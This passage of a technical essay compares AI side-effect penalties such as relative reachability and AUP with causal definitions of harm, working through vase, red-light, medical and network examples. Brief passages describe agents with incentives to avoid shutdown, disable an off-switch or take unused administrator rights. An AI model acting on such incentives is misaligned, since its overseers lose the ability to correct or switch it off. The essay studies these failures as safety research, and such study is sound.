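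Closing the door, braking at the light and putting the vase back on the belt all undo effects of the agent's own earlier actions. We object only to putting the vase back, because rescuing it was the point of the task, whereas opening the door and accelerating were means to an end. The stepwise baseline cannot make this distinction, so it removes the incentive for every kind of offsetting. Stuart Armstrong commented that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time. The pedestrian's death counts against the agent when it sets off but not when it reaches the light.

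Vika proposes going back to inaction from the start as the reference point and using the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. The designer would reward the agent at every step where the vase is intact, instead of once for taking it off the belt. The agent then keeps the vase safe as long as the reward for a step exceeds the penalty for that step. In her view, designers can be expected to describe the task, but not to list everything an agent should not do.

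This division of labour is sensible for a single vase, but less reassuring for an agent that produces benefits its designers didn't ask for. If a delivery robot puts out a house fire, its reward may not depend on whether the house is still standing. A penalty on every change would then give the robot a reason to let the house burn after all.

Her other proposal is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. After the robot rescues the vase, the baseline would be a world in which it does nothing further, so putting the vase back would count as damage. On the road to B, no reward arrives before the light, so the baseline remains the parked car. The method requires rewards to be rare. If the designer also gave small rewards for progress, as designers often do to speed up learning, the baseline would restart while the car was moving, and driving through the red light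 would again be the default. The method still needs rollouts at each restart, since otherwise the agent could set up some damage just before collecting a reward.

Inaction from the start is also a less convenient baseline to compute, because the agent has to track how many steps have passed. At step 10, for example, the baseline is the state that ten steps of inaction would have produced. The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, so standard learning methods are easier to apply. Vika suggests picking one state at random from the inaction run and using it as the baseline throughout.

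### Default actions and the omission problem

Impact researchers can start from a natural idea of doing nothing, but harm researchers found that doing nothing can itself seem harmful. Suppose Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so according to the counterfactual comparative account, she harmed him. Most people would say she merely failed to benefit him. Philosophers call this the omission problem.

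Richens and colleagues solve this problem by making "Alice keeps her clubs" the default action. She did keep them, so the harm is 0. But suppose Alice works in a golf shop and doesn't hand over clubs that Bob has already paid for. The obvious default is now to hand them over, so the harm is 1 if clubs are worth 1 to Bob. In both stories, Bob has clubs if and only if Alice gives them to him, and he values them equally. The structural causal model and the utilities are therefore identical, and the harm differs only because the default does.

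The same thing happens in medicine. In the disease example with two treatments, suppose a patient dies and we ask how much harm someone did to her. The model used by Richens and colleagues gives these answers:

| Case | Action taken | Default action | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander with no duty of care | No treatment | No treatment | 0 |
| Doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 | No treatment | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
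| Doctor whose guidelines require treatment 2 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 | 0 |
| The same doctor | Treatment 2 | No treatment | 0.5 |
| The same doctor | Treatment 2 | Treatment 1 | 0.8 |

The bystander and the negligent doctor do the same thing with the same result. The 0.6 is the chance that treatment 1 would have worked for a patient who died without it. For the doctor who follows her guidelines, Richens and colleagues again recommend comparing her choice with giving no treatment.

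They offer no general method for choosing the default and leave the choice to the practitioner, as with the control group in a study of treatment effects. This is reasonable for a question about a past event, since we can usually tell from the wording which default the person asking has in mind, but an agent planning its next action has no such question to interpret.

The medical cases also show that an inaction baseline treats every agent as a bystander. In reply to a comment, Vika likens doing nothing to never deploying the agent, so if someone dies in the meantime, the death is neither the agent's responsibility nor part of its impact. By this measure, a nursing robot that watches a patient die has no impact, just like a robot that was never in the hospital, and only its task reward can give it a duty to help. Vika tells the same commenter that the baseline should describe what happens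 by default, not what should happen. In the harm tradition, a default action can describe either.

### Default utility

Beckers and colleagues treat the golf clubs the same way they treat the waiter's tip. In their version, Batman keeps a set of clubs he might have given to Robin. This does not harm Robin if the default is Robin's utility without clubs. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and received new clubs at the start of every season, the default might be Robin's utility with clubs, in which case Batman does harm him.

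The designer therefore has to decide what Robin may expect instead of what Batman should have done, and the two questions are closely related. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a hospital uses a system that finds brain tumours more accurately than doctors do. The system misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family argues that a human would probably have found the tumour. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the death should be compared only with other outcomes possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default utility, which states the problem clearly but does not settle it.

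The same default utility applies to everyone who affects a person, so it cannot distinguish a negligent doctor from a bystander beside the same patient.

A default utility also brings back a form of interference. Suppose Bob is about to gamble away his savings, Alice could stop him, and the default utility is his present wealth. If she leaves him alone, she harms him, because he ends up below the default and would not have if she had stepped in. An agent that minimises harm would therefore stop him. Like the starting state, a default utility is a fixed level, so any loss the agent could have prevented can count as harm by the agent. An agent that minimises counterfactual harm with inaction as the default would let Bob gamble.

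The red light example shows the advantage of a fixed default utility. If the car had braked, the pedestrian would have lived, and death has a lower utility than any plausible default. Driving on therefore counts as harm, whatever the agent did earlier and whatever would happen if it did nothing. A method that uses a default action always assigns that action zero harm, so it can count driving on as harm at that point only if the default is to brake.

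### The harm-averse Bellman equation

An agent that acts repeatedly needs a reference point at every step, and Richens and colleagues sketch how to supply one in an appendix. A Bellman equation expresses the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Theirs subtracts harm from the immediate reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) − λ h(s, a, s′) + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)],

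where the outer sum runs over the possible next states s′, the inner sum runs over the next actions a′, and π is the agent's policy. The harm is

h(s, a, s′) = Σ P(S′_ā = s* | s, a, s′) × max{0, R(s, ā, s*) − R(s, a, s′)},

where ā is the default action in state s and s* is a state to which it might have led.

This definition of harm compares two immediate rewards, both calculated from s, the state the agent has already reached. It therefore uses a stepwise baseline without rollouts and misses delayed damage.

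Suppose an agent puts a vase worth 10 on a belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. Let λ be 5, let the default be to do nothing, and ignore discounting. The owner's loss enters the reward when the vase breaks.

| Step | Event | Actual reward | Reward under the default | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent puts the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The belt carries it along | 0 | 0 | 0 |
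| 3 | The vase breaks | −10 | −10 | 0 |

At step 3, doing nothing would not have saved the vase, so the harm is 0 and the agent's total loss is 10. If we compare the whole run with a run in which the agent never touched the vase, the harm is 10 and the total loss is 10 + 5 × 10 = 60. The step-by-step version gives the same result as λ = 0, so the agent's aversion to harm has no effect.

The equation therefore penalises fast damage more than slow damage. Suppose the agent can do its job either by using the belt or by scratching a table, and the scratch is an immediate loss of 2 to the owner. If we leave the reward for the job itself out of the harm, scratching the table lowers the agent's objective by 2 + 5 × 2 = 12 and losing the vase lowers it by 10, so the agent uses the belt and loses the vase. With the whole-run comparison, the reductions are 12 and 60, so the agent scratches the table.

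Richens and colleagues suggest using the equation to choose treatments for depression, with standard treatment as the default. Suppose a new drug helps for a month and then causes a relapse. In the month of the relapse, the equation compares the drug with what standard treatment could do for a patient who is already relapsing. If standard treatment would do no better by then, the calculated harm is 0.

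Comparing long-run values instead of immediate rewards would count the broken vase at step 1, as inaction rollouts do. The agent would incur the harm penalty of 50 at once and lose another 10 when the vase broke. At step 2, taking the vase off the belt would avoid only the loss of 10, since the penalty would already have been incurred. If doing so reduced the agent's reward by 20 through lost time, the agent would leave the vase there. Under the whole-run comparison, taking the vase off would avoid a loss of 60, so the agent would do it. Comparing long-run values at each step therefore has the red-light problem too, except that the agent keeps some reason to undo the damage because its reward includes the owner's loss.

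### Saving a patient and killing him later

The belt example supports comparing whole runs, but this fails in another case. Suppose an agent finds a dying patient, saves him and later kills him. Let the patient's utility be 1 if he is alive at the end and 0 if he is dead. He would also have died if the agent had done nothing from the start, so his utility is 0 in both runs and the killing doesn't count as harm.

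| Reference point and comparison | Saves him and leaves him alive | Saves him and later kills him |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction from the start, losses only | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction from the start, every change | 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction, every change | 1 | 2 |

A harm measure that counts only losses gives the agent no reason to undo the rescue, because the patient is better off than he would have been under inaction. But it also assigns no harm to the killing, since he ends up no worse off than if the agent had never come. If the agent's objective includes the patient's utility, killing him still lowers the objective by 1, but he permanently loses the extra protection of the harm penalty because he once needed help. With λ = 5, killing someone who had never needed rescuing would lower the objective by 6.

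Counting every change from the same baseline is worse, because the penalty is 1 if the patient lives and 0 if he dies, which gives the agent a reason to kill him. Both stepwise versions penalize killing him more than leaving him alive, because they compare killing him with doing nothing after he has recovered. A default utility equal to that of a living patient also gives the right answer, because he would have lived if the agent had not killed him.

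The case casts doubt on one result from the conveyor-belt experiments. Krakovna and colleagues list undiscounted relative reachability with inaction from the start among the combinations that did best across their gridworlds. In the vase world, the agent avoided offsetting because rescuing the vase carried no penalty. But because the vase would have broken anyway, the agent could also have smashed it without penalty. The experiment could not show this because the agent had no reason to smash the vase.

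### When doing nothing is dangerous

Every inaction baseline assumes that inaction is tolerable. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the stepwise baseline does not penalize it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too. A measure that counts every change penalizes the agent just for keeping the car on the road.

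Inaction from the start avoids the problem if the car was parked when the agent took over, but not if it was already moving. The harm formula has the same weakness. Suppose a car is about to hit an obstacle and can swerve into a fence gently or violently. Both swerves would cause less injury than the collision, so if the default is to do nothing, both have zero harm. The agent still prefers the gentle swerve if its objective includes the passenger's utility, but its aversion to harm adds nothing to that preference.

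Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy and comparing the agent with it at each step. The simple policy would represent what normally happens, and the agent would try to improve on it. Richens and colleagues allow something similar, since their default can be a policy, such as the standard rules for treating a disease.

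A good default policy solves several of the earlier problems. If the policy stops at red lights, driving on counts as a loss compared with the default. If it takes vases off belts, even the one-step Bellman equation counts the broken vase as harm. Provided that one step is enough to lift the vase off, the default would have saved it at step 3 and the agent did not, so the harm is 10 and the total cost is 60.

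But whoever writes such a policy has to know about red lights and vases, and impact measures were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. The agent also isn't penalized for any damage the policy itself would do, so if the standard driver speeds, the agent can speed too. A learned policy is easier to obtain than a written one, but it may behave badly in situations that the agent creates and that didn't occur in the policy's training.

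Another commenter, adamShimi, asked whether one could compare both options with the present state. Killing the pedestrian at the red light would then count as a much larger change than braking. Turner replied that he liked this baseline but that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is on now and can pursue many goals, so letting people switch it off would count as a very large change.

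The table below lists these failures for both families. It assumes that the default action is to do nothing unless the row names a policy. "Interference" here includes penalising the agent for losses it merely failed to prevent.

| Reference point | Interference | Offsetting of wanted effects | Misses delayed damage | No penalty for letting damage continue | No penalty for destroying what it saved |
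|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact measures** | | | | | |
| Starting state | Yes | Yes, if the task changes that state | No | No | No |
| Inaction from the start | No | Yes, in most versions | No | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Default policy at each step, with rollouts | Depends on the policy | No | No | Depends on the policy | No |
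| **Harm definitions** | | | | | |
| Default action, whole run | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Default action at each step (Bellman equation) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Default utility | Yes | No | No | No | No |

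## What each family counts as a bad effect

Both definitions of harm count a loss of a person's utility as bad, whereas impact measures count a loss of or change in options, usually the agent's own. An event can therefore be bad under a harm definition but not under an impact measure, or the reverse, even when both compare what happened with the same baseline.

### Four test cases

Suppose a robot does one of four things:

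- It steps on a dry leaf that nobody cares about and crushes it.
- It turns the heating off at bedtime, and the owner shivers until it turns the heating on again in the morning.
- It removes a patient's tumour.
- It gives itself administrator rights on an office network and does not use them.

For the harm definitions, let a healthy, comfortable person have a utility of 1, a person having a cold night 0.7 and a person living with the tumour 0.4. The default action is to do nothing, and the default utility is 1.

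For the impact measures, we compare each action with doing nothing at that step. Each case is a world with two states, such as leaf intact and leaf crushed. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and AUP has two auxiliary rewards, each of which gives 1 for every step spent in one of the two states. The robot cannot restore the leaf or the tumour, but it can turn the heating back on and give up the rights. It can take the rights only now, because the unlocked session that offers them is about to close.

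| Action | Counterfactual harm | Default-utility harm | Relative reachability | AUP, before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing the leaf | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| Turning the heating off | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Removing the tumour | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| Taking the rights | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 9.9 |

The columns use different units, so only numbers in the same column are comparable, except that the two harm columns share a scale.

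Crushing the leaf lowers nobody's utility, so both harms are 0. The relative reachability penalty is 0.5 because the robot can never return to one of the two states. Under AUP, the reward the robot could get for an intact leaf falls from 10 to 1, and the reward it could get for a crushed leaf rises from 8.1 to 9 because the leaf is crushed a step sooner. The harms would be positive if a child had been saving the leaf for a collage. The impact would be smaller if the leaf was about to crumble anyway. If it was going to crumble in two steps, inaction rollouts would reduce the relative reachability penalty from 0.5 to 0.095.

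The tumour gets the same penalties as the leaf, because in both cases the robot moves irreversibly from one state to the other. The patient is better off, so both harms are 0. A surgical robot would still operate if its task reward exceeded the penalty, but a robot with another task would have a reason to leave an illness alone. Under AUP, the penalty for operating rises from 9.9 to 18 if the tumour will be inoperable by the next step, because doing nothing then reduces the attainable reward for a cured patient to 0.

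The heating case reverses the ranking. The owner has a bad night, but the robot could have turned the heating on again at any moment, so its options hardly change. It incurs a small penalty once at bedtime and once in the morning, and the penalty would be no larger if the house had stayed cold for a week. If the baseline were inaction from the start, the penalty would recur at every step, so the duration would matter. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty is 0, but it would be large if the pipes froze and burst. If the owner was used to sleeping in a cold house, the default would be 0.7 and the default-utility harm would be 0.

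Under a causal definition, taking the rights to the network harms no one, because nobody's outcome has changed yet. A designer could extend the outcome to include later events, but the agent would then have to predict its own misuse of the rights, and an agent that expects to behave well would calculate no harm. The designer could also include control of the network in the owner's utility. Relative reachability ignores the agent's new options and penalizes only the step needed to give up the rights.

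AUP heavily penalizes taking the rights only because the opportunity is brief. If the robot could take them at any time, the penalty would be 1.8, the same as for the heating, because doing nothing now would delay the gain by only one step. For the same reason, the basic formula penalizes disabling the off-switch too little. Inaction rollouts fix the off-switch case because the shutdown happens during the rollout, but they wouldn't help if the rights were always available, because the robot could still take them after nine steps of inaction.

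AUP is the only one of the four that can heavily penalise unused power. The same rule also penalises urgent surgery, because both are gains that the agent can make only now.

### How neutral are impact measures?

The argument that impact measures are value-neutral depends on the same overlap between goals that Turner and colleagues use. In their gridworlds, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects, even though these rewards carried no information about what the designers wanted.

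The designer has to choose how to describe the world, and her choice affects the side-effect penalty. Suppose she lists nine places where an intact vase can stand and a single state for a broken one. Breaking the vase then makes nine of the ten states unreachable, so without discounting, the relative reachability penalty is 0.9. If she instead lists a single state for the intact vase and nine arrangements of the pieces, the penalty for the same accident is 0.1. If her description leaves out the vase's condition, there is no penalty for breaking it.

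Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, make a related point about planning programs, which represent the world as a list of facts. People usually write these lists for a particular task and often include no facts about side effects. Lists learned from data may be longer, but a program still can't avoid changing a fact that isn't on its list.

The weights on states also carry a judgement, even when they are all equal. In the table, equal weights make the leaf as important as the tumour, and almost nobody would agree with that.

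The AUP penalty also depends on which auxiliary rewards the designer chooses. If we drop the reward for having a tumour, the penalty for removing the tumour falls from 9.9 to 0.9. A sensible designer would drop that reward because she knows that tumours are bad. Random rewards avoid this choice, but they treat sick and healthy states alike, so the agent is penalised for removing the ability to keep a patient ill.

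Critics also argue that impact measures penalise the wrong effects. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, cite a remark by Amodei and colleagues that an agent need not avoid a side effect everyone likes. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, object that relative reachability and AUP penalise all irreversible effects, including those people want. They add that inaction is an attractive baseline only because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. On this view, an impact measure still relies on people's values, which it takes from the status quo.

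Impact measures are therefore not strictly value-neutral, but they need less information about values than a utility function does. A designer who forgets to specify that vases matter may still protect them by protecting the ability to do many other things, provided that her description of the world includes vases.

### What a utility function leaves open

A causal definition of harm uses a utility function to specify directly what matters, but the designer first has to decide whose utility to use. Suppose a landlord's robot turns off a tenant's heating for a night. The tenant loses 0.3 units of utility and the landlord saves money. In the basic definition of Richens and colleagues, harm concerns the user of the system, so if the user is the landlord, the tenant's loss does not count as harm.

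Anyone calculating counterfactual harm also has to choose a period. Suppose a vaccination gives someone a sore arm, which lowers her utility by 0.3 on the first day, and then makes her 0.02 better off on each of the next 30 days. If we calculate harm separately for each day and add the results, the harm is 0.3. If we calculate it once for the whole month, she has gained 0.3 and the harm is 0. The total change in utility is the same either way, but the total harm differs because gains are replaced with zero before the results are added.

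People's choices may not give an agent enough information to separate the utility function from the default utility. Beckers and colleagues discuss an experiment by Francesco Rigoli and colleagues in which people faced two decisions with the same causal structure and the same chances of winning each sum of money. The experimenters described one as part of a low-value context and the other as part of a high-value context, and people chose differently. Rigoli and colleagues conclude that the context changes the utility function. Beckers and colleagues reply that it could equally well change the default utility, and they know of no experiment that distinguishes the two explanations. An agent that learned from such choices would not know which to adjust, and the two adjustments can lead to different amounts of harm.

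Counting benefits as well as harms requires another judgement. Beckers and colleagues replace the single default with a range, so that an outcome below the range is a harm and one above it is a benefit. If guests at a child's birthday normally bring presents costing $15 to $20, a $17 present is neither a harm nor a benefit. This seems to match how people think about presents, but the designer must choose two numbers for each situation instead of one.

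Both families require the designer to make value judgments. In an impact measure, most of these judgments are built into technical decisions about states and rewards, where people may not notice them. A utility function makes them explicit, but someone still has to assign values to a very large number of outcomes.

### Other people's options

Turner's explanation of why impact matters is closer to the causal definitions of harm than his formula is. In his view, an event matters to people because it changes how well they can get what they want. AUP instead measures the agent's abilities, on the assumption that they change along with everyone else's. In a counterexample from Klassen and colleagues, a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still use it but shorter people can't.

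One approach defines side effects by what happens to other agents' goals. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. The designer lists the goals that others might have and gives each a weight, and the program looks for the plan whose blocked goals have the smallest total weight. A weight can represent either the probability that someone will pursue the goal or the importance of leaving her free to do so. These can differ a lot, since people may value a freedom they rarely use.

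Their main example is a robot truck that has to reach a factory. It leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't cross the oil. A beaver might want to get to a tree or a pile of wood, and a raccoon might want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. Klassen and colleagues compare plans that minimise different things:

| What the plan minimises | Facts changed | Animal goals blocked |
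|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the task | 17 | 3 |
| The number of facts changed | 13 | 3 |
| The number of goals blocked | Not reported | 1 |

Changing fewer facts did not help the animals, because the effect on them depended on which squares stayed clean. The example supports measuring what others can do, although its designers chose a world in which the two approaches give different results. In the other test domains, minimising changed facts sometimes also reduced the number of blocked goals.

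Klassen and colleagues also count a policy side effect when someone can still reach her goal but not by her existing plan. For instance, the raccoon can still reach the fountain by a cleaned route, but not by the path it had chosen. This definition includes the trouble of replanning, which a measure of options would miss. Neither definition protects a goal that the designer left off the list, and Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the listed goals might disrupt others even more.

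Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues bring the idea to reinforcement learning. In their basic version, the agent finishes its task before anyone else acts. It receives its own reward multiplied by a "caring coefficient" α₁, and when it finishes it also receives

γα₂ Σ P(V) V(s′),

where s′ is the final state, each V is a possible value function for whoever acts next, P(V) is its probability and α₂ is the caring coefficient for others. The value functions can belong to agents with different abilities, so the tall robot has a reason to leave the object on a low shelf. When there is no discounting, the simplest future-task bonus, which counts only the agent's own abilities, is a special case.

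This formula rewards the agent for helping as well as for not getting in the way. To reward only the latter, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses

V(s₀) − min(V(s′), V(s₀)) = max(0, V(s₀) − V(s′))

for each value function, compared with leaving everyone as well off as at the start. Counterfactual harm contains the same maximum, with the starting state replaced by the outcome of the default action in the same case. The formula does not replay individual cases, however, so it cannot distinguish the two treatments with an 80% survival rate. In the terms of Richens and colleagues, it is a factual objective. It also allows the agent to damage one of a person's interests and make up for it by improving another.

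In one gridworld, several agents take turns playing with a doll, and each leaves it somewhere for the next. An agent that maximises the average future value puts the doll near most of the others. An agent that maximises the lowest possible future value puts it where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. An agent that counts only losses leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make one of the others worse off. The placements differ only because the objectives combine the agents' interests in different ways.

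In the heating case, the basic version assigns no penalty, because the house is warm again by the time the robot finishes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that this version suits a household robot that works while the residents are away. It can also give the agent a reason never to finish, to avoid the penalty applied at the end. They prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and the agent can always reach an end state.

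Another version gives the agent a share of other agents' rewards at every step, and this would count the cold night. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues test it with two agents that need the same key to make a box. The second agent follows a fixed routine, and the first learns how to act. With α₁ set to 1, they find three kinds of behaviour:

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
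|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| From about 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it when α₂ exceeds 1/90. Letting the second agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8, which leaves the total unchanged, so the first agent does this only when α₂ exceeds 1. These thresholds depend on the units of reward. If we multiplied all of the second agent's rewards by ten, the first agent would let it go first whenever α₂ exceeded 0.1, although nobody's situation would have changed. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may have very different scales and that it may be hard to find coefficients that correct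 for this.

They also do not specify where the value functions come from. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) proposes estimating what another agent would gain or lose by imagining the learning agent in its place. This requires no knowledge of the other agent's reward, but it assumes that the two agents share at least some rewards. For example, a robot unaffected by cold would not count turning off the heating as a bad effect, even if it left people cold.

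### Preferences inferred from the state of the world

Shah and colleagues try to infer which effects people mind from the state in which people have left their surroundings. If a house is full of intact vases, its owner has probably been taking care not to break them. A robot can use this evidence before anyone gives it feedback.

Their method assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the environment for some time before the robot arrives, and that she usually chooses better actions over worse ones. Her reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. For any set of weights θ, the robot can calculate the probability that Alice's behaviour would have led to the state it now observes, s₀, by adding up the probabilities of all the histories that end there. It chooses the weights that make s₀ most likely, with some preference for weights that seemed plausible beforehand.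 It then adds the inferred reward to the one its designer specified.

Shah and colleagues compare this method with relative reachability and with a penalty on any change in the features. In one test, a toy train runs on batteries. There were two batteries when Alice began, and now there is one and the train is running. The robot's task reward is only for reaching a door, but Alice also wants the train to keep running. Relative reachability penalises using the last battery because the robot can't replace it, so the train stops. The inference method infers that Alice wants the train to run, and the robot delivers the battery. The method also wrongly infers that she dislikes batteries, because it can't distinguish wanting to get rid of them from wanting to use them.

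In another test, relative reachability does better. A vase stands on the robot's route but far from any that Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot infers almost nothing and breaks it. Relative reachability protects the vase without any evidence that it matters. (The inference method fails here when the robot knows where Alice started. If it considers every possible starting point, some of her possible routes pass the vase.)

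The results suggest that inference permits wanted changes but fails to protect things that people never had occasion to protect, while an impact penalty protects those things but also discourages wanted changes. In the leaf case, a path covered in crushed leaves would be good evidence that nobody minds them being crushed. The tumour case is harder, because a patient who still has a tumour has not chosen to keep it.

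Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference in changing environments because it learns from the starting state, but it caused none in a test with a moving toy train. The robot using the method gave no weight to the train's position and left it alone, whereas the robot penalized for changing features broke the train to stop it moving. This is only one small environment, but it shows that a robot can learn from the starting state without trying to preserve it.

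The original method requires a designer to write the features by hand, so the designer again has to choose how to describe the state. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) learns the features instead and simulates backwards from the observed state to infer what the person must have done. It concludes that evidence from the observed state cannot completely replace other information about the reward.

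### Adding up harm across people

A measure of harm that covers several people needs a rule for combining the harms to each. Beckers and colleagues begin with the obvious rule, which is to add them up. They argue that this already improves on adding utilities. Suppose Billy, who is healthy, walks past a hospital where five patients will die unless each receives a different organ. Adding utilities favours killing Billy to save them. Beckers and colleagues set each person's default at their current health, and conclude that taking Billy's organs harms him while leaving him alone harms nobody.

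Their conclusion requires a very low default for the patients. Suppose death has a utility of 0, full health 1 and the patients' present condition 0.3, and we use present condition as the default. If the hospital spares Billy, each patient dies, which is worse than the default, and would have lived if the hospital had killed him. The formula then gives a harm of 0.3 for each patient, or 1.5 in total, compared with 1 for killing Billy. Minimising harm would favour killing him whenever the patients' default exceeded 0.2. To avoid this, we have to base the default on the expected course of the patients' illness instead of their present condition.

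If the default action is to do nothing, counterfactual harm avoids this problem, because sparing Billy causes no harm. But an agent that maximises harm-penalised utility still compares 5 − λ for killing Billy with 1 for sparing him, so it spares him only if λ is greater than 4. With ten patients, λ would have to be greater than 9.

Adding harms also allows many small ones to outweigh a large one. The philosopher Alastair Norcross compares three events:

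- One person dies prematurely.
- Five million people have moderate headaches.
- Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death.

According to Norcross, most people think that the death is worse than any number of headaches. In one of his stories, five million people accept the risk of driving to buy headache tablets, so the headaches seem worse than the risk. In another, poisonous gas exposes five million people to the same risk, and this seems worse than the single death. These judgements form a cycle, so no ranking of the three events can satisfy them all.

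Beckers and colleagues reply that the two stories describe different risks. People are used to driving and treat its danger as practically zero, but they give a frightening new risk more weight than its probability warrants. Weighting the probabilities this way removes the cycle. This plausibly describes how people judge risk, but it is less convincing as advice for an agent, because about five people can be expected to die in each story. Beckers and colleagues suggest that ignoring the risk of driving may be reasonable because people value being able to drive when they like. An agent could include that value in people's utility and still count the deaths.

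The distribution of harm matters too. A policy that harms 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 seems worse if all the victims belong to one poor minority than if chance selects them, even though the total harm is the same. Beckers and colleagues therefore propose that the designer list the groups she wants to protect. They add a fixed penalty α to the total harm if the average harm in any of these groups exceeds the population average by more than a margin β.

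Suppose one listed group has 10,000 members, each victim suffers a harm of 1 and β is 0.05. If all the victims come from this group, its average harm is 0.1, while the population's is 0.01, so the penalty applies. If everyone in the population is equally likely to be a victim, the expected harm is 0.01 in every group and the penalty does not apply. A listed group can be as small as one person. If Billy is listed as a group of one, a policy certain to harm him would incur the penalty, but a lottery that gave everyone the same risk would not.

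Like plain unreachability, the rule has the weakness that its penalty does not grow with the damage. A group with an average harm of 0.07 adds as much to the total as one with an average of 0.9. If every available policy harms some listed group disproportionately, all the policies incur the same penalty, and the agent goes back to comparing sums.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest a different rule, in which the agent considers only the expected value of whoever would be worst off. This protects a small group without anyone having to list it. But harm to everyone else doesn't count as long as they remain better off than that person, so the agent could make thousands of comfortable people much poorer without lowering its objective.

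Relative reachability and AUP consider only one agent's options, but AUP can still require a designer to compare different people's interests, as adding up harm does. AUP sums the changes across auxiliary rewards and divides the total by a scale term, without adjusting each reward separately. If one reward ranges from 0 to 100 and the others from 0 to 1, the first can dominate the penalty. A designer who uses a separate auxiliary reward for each person's interests therefore has to decide how those rewards compare.

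## What each measure must know about the world

Once a designer has decided whose interests count, the agent still has to predict what its actions will do. For attainable utility preservation (AUP) and stepwise relative reachability, it needs to know how likely each outcome is under each action. To measure counterfactual harm, it also needs to know how the same person would have fared under a different action. For example, it needs to know whether the patients who die after a treatment would have lived without it, and no experiment reveals this.

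### Separate and joint outcomes

In the disease example, 50% of untreated patients survive, and 80% survive with either treatment. A trial that assigns patients at random gives us these rates, which are the separate outcome distributions of the actions. The joint distribution sorts the same patients by what would happen to them both with and without treatment. Let h be the number per hundred who survive only if untreated. The other groups then follow:

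| Of 100 patients | Survive untreated | Die untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive treated | 50 − h | 30 + h | 80 |
| Die treated | h | 20 − h | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A trial gives the totals but does not determine h. In Richens and colleagues' causal model, h is 0 for treatment 1 and 10 for treatment 2.

AUP needs only the overall survival rate for each action. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 if the patient survives, and the no-op is to leave her untreated. The attainable value is 0.8 after either treatment and 0.5 after the no-op, so each treatment's penalty before scaling is |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.3. AUP therefore penalises the doctor for saving lives, and by the same amount whether or not the treatment also kills some patients. If AUP counted only decreases in attainable value, both penalties would be 0.

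Any other measure that uses only the separate distributions must also give the two treatments the same score, because their distributions are identical. AUP compares averages, and in treatment 2's average the deaths it causes are offset by some of the lives it saves.

Decision theorists drew this distinction long before the work on harm. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) notes that an ordinary influence diagram, a chart of decisions, chance events and payoffs, is enough for making decisions under uncertainty but not for counterfactual reasoning. For counterfactual reasoning, the paper adds a second copy of the decisions and of every chance event that responds to them.

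### When a simulator makes an impact measure counterfactual

Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving the agent and an imaginary reference agent the same random events. This can turn an impact measure into a counterfactual one if we compare the two runs before averaging.

Suppose a computer simulates each patient once with treatment and once without. The agent gets a penalty of 1 whenever the patient dies in the treated run but lives in the untreated one. This penalty is relative reachability for the single state "alive", without dividing by the number of states. We can also penalise every difference between the two runs, as AUP does with averages.

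| Measure | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Losses only, separate random events | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Losses only, shared random events | 0 | 0.1 |
| Every difference, shared random events | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If the two runs use separate random events, they in effect concern different patients, so the penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for both treatments. If they share random events, a patient who is allergic or robust in one run is the same in the other, and the penalty equals the counterfactual harm. Sharing events does not change the AUP penalty, because AUP averages each action's outcomes before comparing them.

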